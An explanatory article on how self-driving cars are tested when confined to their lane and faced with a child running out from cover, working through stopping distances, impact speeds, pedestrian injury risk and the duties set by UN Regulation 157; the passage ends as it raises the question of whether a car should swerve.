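# Lane-confined driving and sudden pedestrian entry as tests of self-driving cars

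## What are these two tests, and what do they test?

Engineers and regulators use two traffic situations, lane-confined driving and sudden pedestrian entry, to test how self-driving cars make decisions. In the first, the car cannot leave its lane, so it can only brake, hold its speed or accelerate. In the second, a pedestrian, often a child, enters the road from behind something that blocked the car's view, such as a hedge or a parked van. Testers run both tests in simulation and on closed tracks with dummies. They can also combine the two, so that a child appears close ahead of a car that cannot steer around the child.

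Both tests examine the driving policy, the part of a self-driving system that chooses speed and path from what the car perceives. *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements* (Rao, Deosthale and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, divides a self-driving system into four subsystems. Sensing and perception turn raw sensor data into a list of objects. Planning, which corresponds to the driving policy, decides what to do about those objects, and control works the brakes and steering.

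Testers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle. A scenario specifies the road, the other road users, where they all start and how they move. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test as a stimulus and a response. The tester fixes the stimulus, which consists of q₀, the ego vehicle's starting state, and s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the successive states of everything else that moves. The response is q₁ to qₙ, the ego vehicle's states as it drives. A checking program then returns "pass" or "fail".

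That only works in a closed-loop test, where the car's actions change what happens next. A cheaper method is to play the software a recording of a human's drive and compare the software's choices with the human's. But if the software brakes late, this has no effect on the drive, because the recorded car still brakes when the human did.

### Why testers construct the danger

Waiting for these events on public roads takes too long. The United States had 2.20 pedestrian deaths per billion vehicle miles in 2024, or one in about 455 million miles, according to *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026), the yearly count by GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices. A hundred test cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would need about 62 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about ten times as common, so the same fleet might meet one every six years, but its software would have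 changed many times in between.

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, accept test mileage as proof for driver-assistance systems but call it economically unacceptable for higher levels of automation. They propose deliberately varying the test situations instead. Road testing also puts a real person in danger when a rare event occurs.

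### A car that cannot leave its lane

Four things can confine a car to its lane. A barrier can block the way out, as on a bridge or beside roadworks, and so can another vehicle while it is alongside. Traffic rules can forbid a swerve even where there is room for one, as with a double solid line. Some systems are also designed to stay in their lane, such as the lane-keeping systems that UN Regulation 157 covers.

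Testers confine the car to its lane because swerving into an empty neighbouring lane can hide a mistake. In *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements*, the second part of the NHTSA work, Rao, Salaani and colleagues (2023) discuss a situation in which the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped one. The draft procedure they started from requires the car to stop, but they point out that this criterion may not suit a more automated car, which may steer round the stopped vehicle instead. A car that does so may have been driving sensibly, or it may have approached much too fast and avoided a crash because the next lane was free. If that lane is closed, the result depends only on the car's speed and braking.

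How the tester confines the car to its lane also matters. Both NHTSA reports rule out scenarios that dictate the test car's own inputs, because a car that obeys an instruction shows only that it follows commands. So the tester blocks the next lane with a wall or a lorry and leaves the car's steering connected. These obstacles are unnecessary only if the system is designed to stay in its lane.

### A pedestrian who appears without warning

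In the sudden-entry scenario, for example, a child playing in bushes beside a highway runs out in front of a car doing 100 km/h. The bushes are an occlusion, an object that blocks the car's view. The exposure is the moment the child first becomes visible, and the reaction window is the time from then until contact if the car does nothing. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second, so a child exposed 40 metres ahead leaves a window of 1.4 seconds.

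The highway example is hypothetical. A documented case happened on a city street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, where a Waymo robotaxi with no safety operator aboard struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries, according to NHTSA's summary, which The Autopian quotes.

GHSA describes the pedestrians killed on American interstates, freeways and expressways as stranded motorists who had left their vehicles, construction workers, first responders and tow-truck drivers. It counts 849 pedestrian deaths on interstates in 2024 and 313 on other freeways and expressways, together 16.6% of the year's pedestrian deaths on a known type of road. More than 80% of the deaths on these fast roads came after dark. Across all roads, traffic killed 7,080 pedestrians in the United States that year, of whom 172 were 14 or younger, according to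 NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026). A child running out of bushes is a more realistic scenario on a principal arterial, the American planning term for a through road with driveways and ordinary junctions, than on a freeway. Principal arterials had 2,651 pedestrian deaths, more than any other type of road.

The highway version is still worth testing because of the speeds involved. In GHSA's figures for 2019 to 2024, pedestrians who dashed or darted into a road were involved in 36,699 crashes, of which 6% were fatal. Pedestrians crossing expressways were involved in 4,170 crashes, of which 56.7% were fatal. The two groups therefore had similar numbers of fatal crashes, roughly 2,200 and 2,400.

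*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo carried passengers on freeways in five metropolitan areas until November 2026. That month, California banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere, keeping only tests with a specialist at the wheel. Self-driving trucks still use freeways. *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45* (Herger, 2026) shows one with no driver. Kodiak runs trucks on the same Texas interstate with an observer aboard, whom it plans to remove by the end of the year, according to *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026).

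### From one sentence to thousands of tests

"A child runs from behind a hedge into the path of a car that cannot leave its lane" is what Menzel and colleagues call a functional scenario, a description in words that experts can discuss. Nobody can run it yet. The next step attaches a range of values to each term and yields a logical scenario. Rao and colleagues suggested these starting ranges for encounters with pedestrians and cyclists:

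| What the tester sets | Suggested range |
|---|---|
| Speed limit | 8 to 89 km/h, or the system's own limits |
| Car's distance when the pedestrian starts to move | 5 to 100 m |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0 to 32 km/h |
| Pedestrian's starting offset from the car | up to 7 m to either side |
| Lane width | 2.4 to 4.2 m |
| Road friction | 0.1 (roughly ice) to 1 (dry, with good grip) |
| Other traffic | none, or as many vehicles as the test requires |

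The distance at exposure is not on the list because it follows from the other values and the position of the hedge. When a car travels at 100 km/h and a child runs at 10 km/h, the car moves ten metres for each metre the child runs. If the child starts six metres from the point of contact when the car is 60 metres away, and runs two metres before coming out from behind the hedge, the exposure happens at 40 metres. If the child started two metres farther back, the car would pass before the child reached the point of contact, so the run would test nothing. For this reason Menzel and colleagues allow a logical scenario to include conditions that relate its values to each other.

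According to *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023), an established European test moves its child dummy at 5 km/h, although even young children can run twice as fast, so the results carry over to open roads only to a limited extent. At twice the speed, the child gets from the edge of the hedge to the car's path in half the time.

A car following close behind makes hard braking risky, and its simulated driver has to be able to react. If the tester fixes that car's motion in advance, it will drive into an ego vehicle that brakes properly.

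A tester can run only a concrete scenario, which has one value from each range. Suppose the tester chooses six car speeds, five exposure distances, four pedestrian speeds, three starting offsets, three lane widths, three road surfaces, and a following car that is either present or absent. A one-sentence description then produces 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 6,480 combinations. Doubling the number of values for each of the seven would produce 829,440. Most of the ranges are continuous, so there is no natural limit to the number of values, as Menzel and colleagues note, and the tester has to choose representative ones.

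Many of the combinations are useless. In some, the child reaches the car's path after the car has passed, so they can't collide. In others, no car could avoid the child. Li and colleagues warn that such tests produce false rejections, which are failures that don't indicate a fault in the car. They also describe the opposite error, a test so lenient that cars pass whether they drive recklessly or carefully.

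Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, keep a scenario if a search finds at least one way for the car to avoid the collision. Starting from the car's current state, their program calculates every position the car could reach in the next time step, within its limits of steering and acceleration. It discards positions that are off the road or inside another vehicle, then repeats the procedure from each remaining position. Any path that reaches the end of the scenario is safe. If there are none, the program moves the start back half a second and tries again, which also identifies the latest moment at which the car could still have avoided the collision.

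Their simulations had other vehicles steer at the car in freeway traffic, but the method would suit a lane-confined test if the program also discarded every position outside the lane. In their example, the safe paths required a lane change, which a wall would have blocked. They generated about 240 scenarios an hour on one machine, so the 6,480 above would take a little over a day.

### Three failures that end in the same collision

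When a run ends with the car hitting the child, a verdict of "fail" alone does not show which of three things went wrong. The car may not have detected the child, although the child was in plain view. It may have detected the child but responded late, too gently, or not at all. Or it may have been going too fast to stop in the distance left, even though it detected the child at once and braked as hard as it could.

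A tester can tell these failures apart if the run's log shows when the child came into view, how fast the car was going at that moment, when the system registered a pedestrian, and when the brakes came on. A long delay before the system registered the child points to perception, and a long delay between registration and braking points to the policy's response. If neither delay is long and the car braked hard, it was going too fast before the child came into view.

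The two tests target the last two failures. In simulation, a tester can exclude perception by giving the planner a correct list of objects, and Rao and colleagues restrict their scenarios to this kind of information. For a sudden-entry test, the list must omit the child until the line of sight opens, because otherwise the test no longer includes occlusion. Perception still needs separate tests. In Californian reports from 2014 to 2016, which the 2023 NHTSA report cites, perception problems caused about 11% of disengagements, which are instances when a self-driving system stopped driving during a road test.

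Excessive speed is the easiest of the three to overlook, because the mistake comes before anything has visibly gone wrong. Waymo says its system detected the child in Santa Monica as soon as the child began to emerge from behind the SUV. If so, perception worked, which leaves the braking and the speed beforehand to examine. NHTSA's summary mentions school drop-off hours, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, all reasons to slow down before any child ran out.

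## How much time and road does a car need to avoid a child who appears suddenly?

At 108 km/h, a car needs about 71 metres to stop on a dry road, but a child who runs out from behind a hedge may leave it only 32 metres. Even if the car brakes hard, it will still be travelling at about 90 km/h when it reaches the child. To be sure of stopping in time, it would need to be travelling at about 33 km/h before the child comes into view. These figures come from a single worked example.

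### The road needed to stop

Suppose the car travels at v = 30 m/s, which is 108 km/h. At first its speed doesn't change, because the system has to register the child and the brakes have to build up pressure. Call this response delay τ (the Greek letter tau) and set it at 0.5 seconds. The car covers v·τ = 15 metres in that time. It then brakes with a steady deceleration a of 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Its speed falls to zero in v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a) = 56 metres. The total is:

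stopping distance = v·τ + v²/(2a)

The delay distance grows in proportion to speed, but the braking distance grows with its square. At 54 km/h, half the speed, the car travels 7.5 metres during the delay and 14 while braking, about 22 in all.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, chose the same delay and braking limit for the rule-based driver whose stops they use as training examples. Engineers also use the braking term to calculate a maximum speed from a given distance. The safety layer in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) calculates √(2ad), the highest speed from which a car with deceleration a can stop within a distance d, and slows the car whenever it exceeds that speed.

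### The speed left at impact

The child comes into view 3 metres to the side of the car's path and runs at 2.8 m/s (about 10 km/h), an ordinary running speed for a child. In *How Long Does It Take to Stop?*, Tomasch, Hoschopf and colleagues (2025) asked 93 children aged six to ten to run as they would on a road, and timed them. The six-year-olds averaged 9.6 km/h and the oldest group averaged 11.4 km/h.

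The child therefore reaches the car's path after T = 3/2.8 = 1.07 seconds. With the worst timing, the car would arrive at that same moment, which means it is v·T = 32 metres away when the child appears. It uses up 15 of those metres before the brakes work and has 17 left. Every metre of braking takes the same amount, 2a, off the square of the speed:

(impact speed)² = v² − 2a·(v·T − v·τ) = 900 − 16 × 17.1 = 626

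The impact speed is the square root of 626, about 25 m/s or 90 km/h. By then the car has covered 45% of its stopping distance but lost only 17% of its speed, partly because of the delay and partly because a braking car loses most of its speed towards the end. Halfway through its braking distance, it still has 71% of its initial speed.

Braking delays the car's arrival by only 0.05 seconds, so the child has run 15 centimetres into its path. A child who appears when the car is farther away gets farther across. If the car is 1.9 metres wide, its front hits any child who appears between a little over 30 metres and about 46 metres ahead. The impact speed falls from about 90 km/h to 72 km/h over that range. Beyond 46 metres, a child who keeps running has cleared the car's path before it arrives. The dangerous range is about 15 metres long, which the car covers in half a second.

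### The highest speed that still allows a stop

A car can't choose when the child appears, but it can choose its speed. To find the highest speed at which even the worst-timed child is safe, set the distance available equal to the distance needed:

v·T = v·τ + v²/(2a)

Dividing by v and rearranging gives:

v = 2a·(T − τ)

In the example this is 16 × 0.57 = 9.1 m/s, or 33 km/h.

At 33 km/h or less, the front of the car can't hit this child, whenever the child comes out. At 68 km/h it can, even though the car could stop within 32 metres. The car covers 20 metres in 1.07 seconds at that speed, so in the worst case the child appears 20 metres ahead, which is too close for the car to stop.

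The formula assumes that the car has to stop. Slowing down is sometimes enough to let the child get across, but not here, because a car travelling at 33 km/h stops 1.64 seconds after the child appears, and the child needs 1.75 seconds to clear the car's width. The formula also leaves no gap between the stopped car and the child's path. Luo and colleagues require a gap of one metre, which lowers the highest speed in the example from 33 to 24 km/h.

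### Surface, delay and offset

The table changes one thing in the example at a time. Its friction values for rain, snow and ice come from *General Obstacle Avoidance Capability Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a proposal for highway-speed tests. Multiplying a friction value by the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s², gives the maximum braking deceleration.

| What changes | Road needed to stop from 108 km/h | Impact speed from 108 km/h | Highest speed that allows a stop |
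|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71 m | 90 km/h | 33 km/h |
| Rain (friction 0.7) | 81 m | 93 km/h | 28 km/h |
| Snow (friction 0.3) | 168 m | 102 km/h | 12 km/h |
| Ice (friction 0.1) | 474 m | 106 km/h | 4 km/h |
| No delay at all | 56 m | 71 km/h | 62 km/h |
| Delay of 0.88 s | 83 m | 102 km/h | 11 km/h |
| Delay of 1.17 s | 91 m | 108 km/h | none |
| Child appears 1 m from the path | 71 m | 108 km/h | none |
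| Child appears 5 m from the path | 71 m | 61 km/h | 74 km/h |
| Child sprints at 13.6 km/h | 71 m | 99 km/h | 17 km/h |
| Child walks at 5 km/h | 71 m | 37 km/h | 96 km/h |

At 108 km/h, ice has little effect on the impact speed because the car has hardly any time to brake before it hits the child. But ice greatly lowers the speed at which the car would have been safe.

Each tenth of a second gained by responding faster or seeing the child earlier raises the highest safe speed by almost 6 km/h. A hedge one metre farther from the car's path raises it by about 21 km/h. The child's speed matters just as much. If the child moved at 5 km/h, like the dummy in the established European test, the car could stop in time from 96 km/h, nearly three times the highest safe speed for a running child.

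The two longer delays are measurements from production cars. Taylor (2024), in *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, drove ten cars built between 2019 and 2022 towards a dummy that walked out from behind a fence, and left the braking to each car's emergency system. The median time from when half the dummy was visible until full braking was 1.17 seconds, and a tenth of the runs took 0.88 seconds or less. In 12 of 207 runs, the system didn't brake at all. With the median delay, the worst-timed child in the example reaches the car's path before full braking begins, whatever the car's speed.

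The table slightly overstates the effect of the delay in these cars because it counts the whole delay as time without braking. Braking force was already building during that time and slowed the cars by a median of 2.9 km/h, equivalent to about a tenth of a second of full braking. Taylor also warns that such a system may wait until only full braking would be enough, to give the driver a chance to act first. A self-driving car has no driver to wait for, so half a second is a reasonable assumption, though an optimistic one compared with these ten cars.

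### Steering instead of braking

After the delay, the car has 0.57 seconds before it reaches the child. If it swerves hard, accelerating sideways at 5 m/s², it moves ½ × 5 × 0.57² = 0.8 metres to the side. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.75-metre lane has about 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so it just stays in its lane.

Whether moving sideways within the lane helps depends on how far the child has got. If the child has only just reached the edge of the car's path, moving 0.8 metres is enough for a narrow miss. A child who had come out a third of a second earlier would be in front of the middle of the car. The car would then have to move at least 0.95 metres, half its width, and the lane doesn't have that much room.

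Even the narrow miss takes the car well over the lane line, because after shifting 0.8 metres it is moving sideways at almost 3 m/s and needs another 0.8 metres to straighten out. To stay in its lane, it would have to start steering back after 0.43 seconds, and it would then have shifted only about 0.7 metres when it reached the child. These figures assume that the car moves sideways as soon as the steering acts. In track experiments at 65 km/h, *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022) found that the sideways movement built up late when the system used steering alone, mainly because the steering lagged behind the command. Braking the wheels individually, which also turns a car, moved it sideways sooner. If a car swerves without braking and still hits the child, it does so at 108 km/h, instead of the 90 km/h it would have slowed to by braking.

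With enough room to the side, though, a car can often avoid the child in less distance by steering than by braking. Shifting a car sideways by y metres at a sideways acceleration s takes √(2y/s) seconds, so the road it needs grows in proportion to speed, while the braking distance grows with the square of speed. The two distances are equal at v = 2a·√(2y/s), where a is the braking deceleration. With the accelerations used here, that is 36 km/h for a shift of one metre and 52 km/h for two. At 108 km/h, a two-metre shift takes 27 metres of road after the delay, and braking to a stop takes 56. The extra distance a car needs because it must stay in its lane is therefore greatest at highway speeds.

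In *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues simulated a compact car and got results that agree with this simple calculation. Braking needed less road below 30 km/h, and steering needed less above 60 km/h. Between those speeds, the answer depended on how far sideways the car had to move. But when a pedestrian ran out at 8 km/h and was in line with the middle of the car's front, steering failed at every speed, while braking avoided the collision at speeds up to 40 km/h.

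A rule in the study accounts for part of that failure. To prevent false alarms, Esquer and colleagues let the system act only when the pedestrian was within a metre of the car, reasoning that pedestrians need about a metre to stop. Tomasch and colleagues found that running children need about 1.8 metres to stop. A system that acted at 1.8 metres would gain 0.36 seconds with a pedestrian running at 8 km/h. It couldn't safely act much earlier on the child's movement alone, because a child 3 metres away may still stop at the kerb.

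### Braking and steering at once

Braking and steering share a tyre's limited grip. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) describes the limit as a friction ellipse whose size is proportional to the road's friction and the car's weight. If the grip is the same in every direction, the ellipse is a circle, and the braking acceleration a and sideways acceleration s must satisfy a² + s² ≤ (friction × 9.81)².

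On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.85, the tyres can provide at most 8.3 m/s² of combined braking and sideways acceleration. Braking at 8 m/s² while swerving at 5 m/s² would require 9.4 m/s², so the tyres would slide and the car would achieve neither rate in full. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² has only about 2.4 m/s² left for steering, enough to shift it 0.4 metres before it reaches the child.

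The trade-off is much better in the other direction. A car that swerves at 5 m/s² can still brake at 6.7 m/s². It then shifts the full 0.8 metres, and if it still hits the child, it does so at about 93 km/h rather than 90. On snow, the combined limit for braking and swerving is about 2.9 m/s², so the car can do little of either. Whether the car may or should swerve is a separate question from whether its tyres allow it.

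### What the impact speed means for the child

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, used 202 American crashes with known or reconstructed impact speeds to estimate how likely a pedestrian is to die. The risk was 10% at 50 km/h, 50% at 68 and 90% at 86. Applying their curve to the worst-timed child gives these approximate figures:

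| Car's speed when the child appears | Impact speed | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 33 km/h | 0 | none |
| 40 km/h | 17 km/h | under 1% |
| 50 km/h | 29 km/h | 1% |
| 60 km/h | 40 km/h | 3% |
| 80 km/h | 61 km/h | 30% |
| 108 km/h | 90 km/h | 93% |

Without braking, the risk of death would be about 99% at 108 km/h and about a quarter at 60 km/h. Emergency braking therefore does little for the child at highway speed but prevents most of the deaths at 60 km/h. Even an impact at 24 km/h carries a 10% risk of serious injury, according to Monfort and Mueller. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary by IIHS, the insurers' institute where both work, reports that slowing from 30 to 25 mph (48 to 40 km/h) lowers that risk from 50% to 32%.

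These percentages exclude everyone under 16, whom Monfort and Mueller left out because a car's front hits a shorter body in a different place. The height of the front matters even for adults. At 56 km/h, the risk of a serious injury was 52% with a car of median height and 91% with a pickup of median height. Children may well fare worse than the table suggests, at least with large vehicles. Ionescu (2025), in *Study*, reports British research in which very large SUVs raised the risk of death by 44% for pedestrians and cyclists overall, and by 82% for children. The estimates for the highest speeds are also less certain than those for middle speeds, because only a quarter of the 202 crashes happened at more than 61 km/h.

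### When no car could avoid the collision

A collision becomes physically unavoidable once nothing the car can do would prevent it, given the limits of its tyres, its response delay and the space around it. Esquer and colleagues call this point the last moment to intervene. At 120 km/h, it comes about two seconds before contact if the car can only brake.

The definition needs a starting moment, because a collision that is unavoidable from one moment can be easily avoidable from an earlier one. In the example, braking can't prevent the collision once the child is in view. Even without the assumed delay, a car that braked fully the instant the child appeared would still hit the child at 71 km/h. Some seconds earlier, the car could have prevented the collision by slowing to 33 km/h.

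A few collisions are unavoidable at any speed. A child who first becomes visible less than 1.4 metres from the car's path reaches the path within the half-second before the brakes work. With the worst timing, the car hits the child at the speed it was already travelling, whether that was 20 km/h or 108 km/h. Driving more slowly doesn't prevent this collision, but it does reduce the injury.

For the same reason, a test can be useful even if no car could avoid the collision. In one of the highway tests in *General Obstacle Avoidance Capability Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles*, a vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped one, while traffic blocks the lane the test car could escape into. At 120 km/h, the test car is at most 67 metres, or two seconds, from the stopped vehicle. With the delay and braking of the worked example, it would need 86 metres to stop, so it would hit the vehicle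 at more than 60 km/h. The proposed scoring therefore gives credit for the speed the car loses before the impact.

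## What should a car do when it cannot leave its lane?

A car that cannot leave its lane has to avoid collisions almost entirely by slowing down. Even before any danger appears, it should therefore keep to a speed and a following gap that leave it room to stop. If something blocks the lane, the car should brake early, and brake hard if that isn't enough. It can also move over within the lane, which usually has some spare width. It should cross the lane marking only if it already knows the space on the other side is clear.

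UN Regulation 157 puts most of this into law. It governs Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS), which control steering, braking and acceleration once a driver switches them on. The first version, which took effect in January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The current version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), allows up to 130 km/h. The United Nations treaty register (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

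### Which markings the car may cross

Paragraph 5.2.1 requires the system to keep the car inside its lane. If the car's sensors cover the front, sides and rear well enough to judge the risk, paragraph 5.2.1.1 permits the car to leave the lane deliberately in four cases: to change lanes, to make way for emergency vehicles, to edge round an obstacle that partly blocks the lane, or to swerve over the marking in an emergency.

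Edging round an obstacle is a slow, planned movement. The car may do it only if it can't make an ordinary lane change and the manoeuvre adds no risk. It should accelerate sideways at no more than 1 m/s², a fifth of the rate in the hard swerve from the worked example. If it crosses the lane marking by more than a metre, it has to check the next lane as it would for a lane change.

A manufacturer can build a system that never crosses a lane marking, but only for speeds up to 60 km/h. A faster system must be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, the controlled stop it makes when the driver ignores a request to take over. A system approved for 130 km/h can therefore leave its lane, so a tester who wants to confine it needs a physical obstacle, such as a wall or a lorry.

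### A speed and a gap that allow a stop

Paragraph 5.2.4 contains the central duty. At any operating speed, the system must be able to stop the car behind a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane, even if it could also swerve round the obstacle.

To make this possible, the regulation limits the system's top speed according to its detection range, the distance at which it can reliably recognise an object ahead. A top speed of 60 km/h requires a range of 46 metres, 100 km/h requires 90 metres, and 130 km/h requires 150 metres. These distances assume braking at 5 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. Braking at that rate from 130 km/h takes 130 metres, which leaves 20 metres, or a little over half a second, for the system to respond. The half-second delay in the worked example is therefore about what the regulation allows for at high speed.

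Fog shortens the detection range and ice lengthens the braking distance, so the system has to lower its maximum speed until the car can stop within its detection range. If fog cuts the range from 150 metres to 75, the top speed falls to 90 km/h. On snow that limits braking to 2.9 m/s², a car with the full 150 metres of range and a half-second delay would have to stay below about 102 km/h. But a long detection range along the road does not help when someone steps out from the side 40 metres ahead.

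The regulation also sets a minimum gap to the vehicle in front, which at 60 km/h is 1.6 seconds, or 27 metres. A car with the delay and braking of the worked example needs 26 metres to stop from that speed, so it could stop even if the vehicle ahead swerved away and revealed an obstacle where that vehicle's rear bumper had been.

Above 60 km/h, the regulation leaves the following distance to national traffic rules. To make the same stop from 130 km/h, a car would need a gap of 100 metres, or 2.8 seconds. A two-second gap is only 72 metres, which is enough if the vehicle ahead brakes, because that vehicle also needs road to stop, but not if it has been blocking the view of something stationary just in front of it.

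### Braking early and braking hard

The threshold between ordinary and emergency braking is also 5 m/s². If braking more gently than that would not prevent a collision, the regulation calls the situation an imminent collision risk, and paragraph 5.3 requires an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary.

Suppose a person is standing in the lane and the car approaches at 130 km/h, again with a half-second delay. If the system registers the person at 150 metres, the car can stop by braking at 5 m/s². At 120 metres it has to brake at 6.4 m/s², which makes this an emergency. At 90 metres even 8 m/s² isn't enough, and the car hits the person at 45 km/h. The car covers each 30 metres in less than a second.

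A car can be too quick to brake. One of the approval tests puts a harmless object in the lane, such as a manhole lid or a small branch, and the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for it. A car that makes an emergency stop for a branch risks being hit from behind.

The system can't leave the emergency to the driver either. After it asks the driver to take over, it normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds before starting a minimum risk manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time.

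Another vehicle can also use up the gap by cutting in. The regulation requires the car to avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in if

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

v_rel is the difference between the two vehicles' speeds, and TTC, the time to collision, is the gap divided by that difference. TTC is measured when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the marking. The rule applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that.

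If a van travelling at 80 km/h moves into the lane of a car travelling at 130 km/h, the speed difference is 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. The threshold is then 13.9/12 + 0.35 = 1.51 seconds, which at 13.9 m/s corresponds to a gap of 21 metres. The calculation uses the stopping-distance formula from the worked example, with the speed difference in place of the speed, a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s².

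If the van cuts in closer than that, this rule doesn't require the car to avoid the collision, but the car must still minimise the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver would. If the car had slowed to 105 km/h by the time it came up beside the van, a gap of between six and seven metres would have been enough. Slowing down near much slower traffic is therefore one of the most useful things a lane-confined car can do.

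### Swerving over the marking

An emergency manoeuvre can include steering as well as braking. The car may freely use the spare width of its lane. Crossing the marking is what the regulation calls an evasive lane crossing, and paragraph 5.3.5 attaches conditions to it:

- The crossing must be at least as safe as braking, both for the people in the car and for other road users.
- The car must have enough information about the road in front, beside and behind to judge the risk.
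- It must not hit another vehicle or road user in its new path.
- It must not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably.
- It must signal the manoeuvre, and aim to return to its lane afterwards.

The system should also aim not to cross at all if the danger was within its detection range before the collision risk became imminent. A car that had time to brake shouldn't rely on swerving, so crossing is mainly for dangers that appear late.

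Suppose a lorry ahead changes to the lane on its left and reveals a person standing 90 metres in front of a car travelling at 130 km/h. If the car stays in its lane, it hits the person at 45 km/h, as above. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, an adult's risk of death at that speed is between 3% and 10%. If the car swerves right at 5 m/s², it moves two metres sideways in 0.9 seconds. Including the delay, this takes 50 metres of road, so the car comfortably misses the person. Whether the car may swerve depends on what is in the right-hand lane.

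The system can hardly wait until the lorry has moved to check the neighbouring lanes, so in practice it has to track them all the time, including fast traffic from behind. The regulation is also vague about how much an evasive crossing may disrupt that traffic, giving no figure and only the word "unmanageably". In an ordinary lane change, by contrast, the car must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s², and in a minimum risk manoeuvre it should aim to stay within 3.7 m/s².

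### A pedestrian crossing the road

Drivers may switch on an ALKS only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and that have a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. The United Nations text nevertheless includes duties towards pedestrians, which vary with what the person is doing and how fast the car is going:

| Pedestrian | Car's speed | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
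| Stands in the lane | Any at which the system operates | Stop before reaching the person |
| Walks across in plain view at up to 5 km/h | Up to 60 km/h | Avoid the collision |
| Walks across in plain view at up to 5 km/h | Above 60 km/h | Use "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision" |
| Runs out from behind a hedge | Any | Minimise the risk, at least as well as a competent and careful human driver |

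The two middle rows come from paragraph 5.2.5.3. The firm duty up to 60 km/h is also limited to cases where the car would hit the pedestrian within 20 centimetres of the middle of its front.

The regulation requires a car at 130 km/h to avoid a person who stands in the lane but not one who walks into it. It gives no reason, but geometry may explain the difference. The car has to start responding τ + v/(2a) seconds before it would reach the pedestrian, according to the stopping-distance formula. At 60 km/h, that is 1.5 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h is then 2.1 metres from the middle of the lane, or about 30 centimetres outside a lane 3.75 metres wide. At 130 km/h, it is 2.8 seconds, and the pedestrian is still almost two metres outside the lane.

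On a highway, someone two metres outside the lane may be on the hard shoulder next to a broken-down car, with no intention of crossing. Making an emergency stop for every such person would create other dangers. The car could instead slow down moderately and move to the far side of its lane, as a careful human driver probably would.

Paragraph 5.2.5.3 doesn't require those particular steps. It doesn't define the strategies, so a system that slows by 10 km/h and one that brakes fully could both comply. The duty also begins only when the system detects a pedestrian crossing the road. A more general clause calls for "anticipatory behaviour" when a critical situation could develop, and mentions pedestrians as an example, but gives no speeds or distances. The approval tests don't resolve this either, because an authority has to test a walking pedestrian only at car speeds up to 60 km/h, and assesses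 higher speeds if it thinks this is justified. Otherwise, much depends on how well the manufacturer persuades the authority in writing.

The firm duty does not cover a child who runs out of the bushes in front of a car doing 100 km/h, for three separate reasons. The bushes hide the child, the child runs at about 10 km/h, and the car is travelling faster than 60 km/h. This can happen even where pedestrians are banned, because the regulation requires a barrier between opposing traffic but does not require a fence between the road and the bushes. GHSA's figures for American interstates show that people do get onto roads of this kind.

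Later amendments haven't closed the gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks changes to the regulation, lists four supplements to the 130 km/h version, the latest from June 2025. They deal with data recording, references to other regulations, electromagnetic interference, and the conditions for ordinary lane changes, but don't change the rules on stopping, pedestrians or evasive crossings.

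A broader regulation may eventually matter more. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a UN forum approved rules for fully automated driving, which require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver. UN News expected them to take effect within about a month. A notice from the United Nations (2026) sets a longer timetable for the regulation that the parties to Regulation 157 would apply. The parties have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

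According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks and more on monitoring and on a safety case, the manufacturer's argument that the system is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposed fifth supplement that would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from Regulation 157. For those systems, how a car travelling at 130 km/h should respond to a pedestrian would then depend even more on the manufacturer's argument.

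### Should a car that can swerve do so?

Regulation 157 permits a car to leave its lane to avoid a collision but doesn't require manufacturers to build cars that can. For cars that can, there is still the moral question of whether to stay in the lane or swerve when someone may be in the way on either path.

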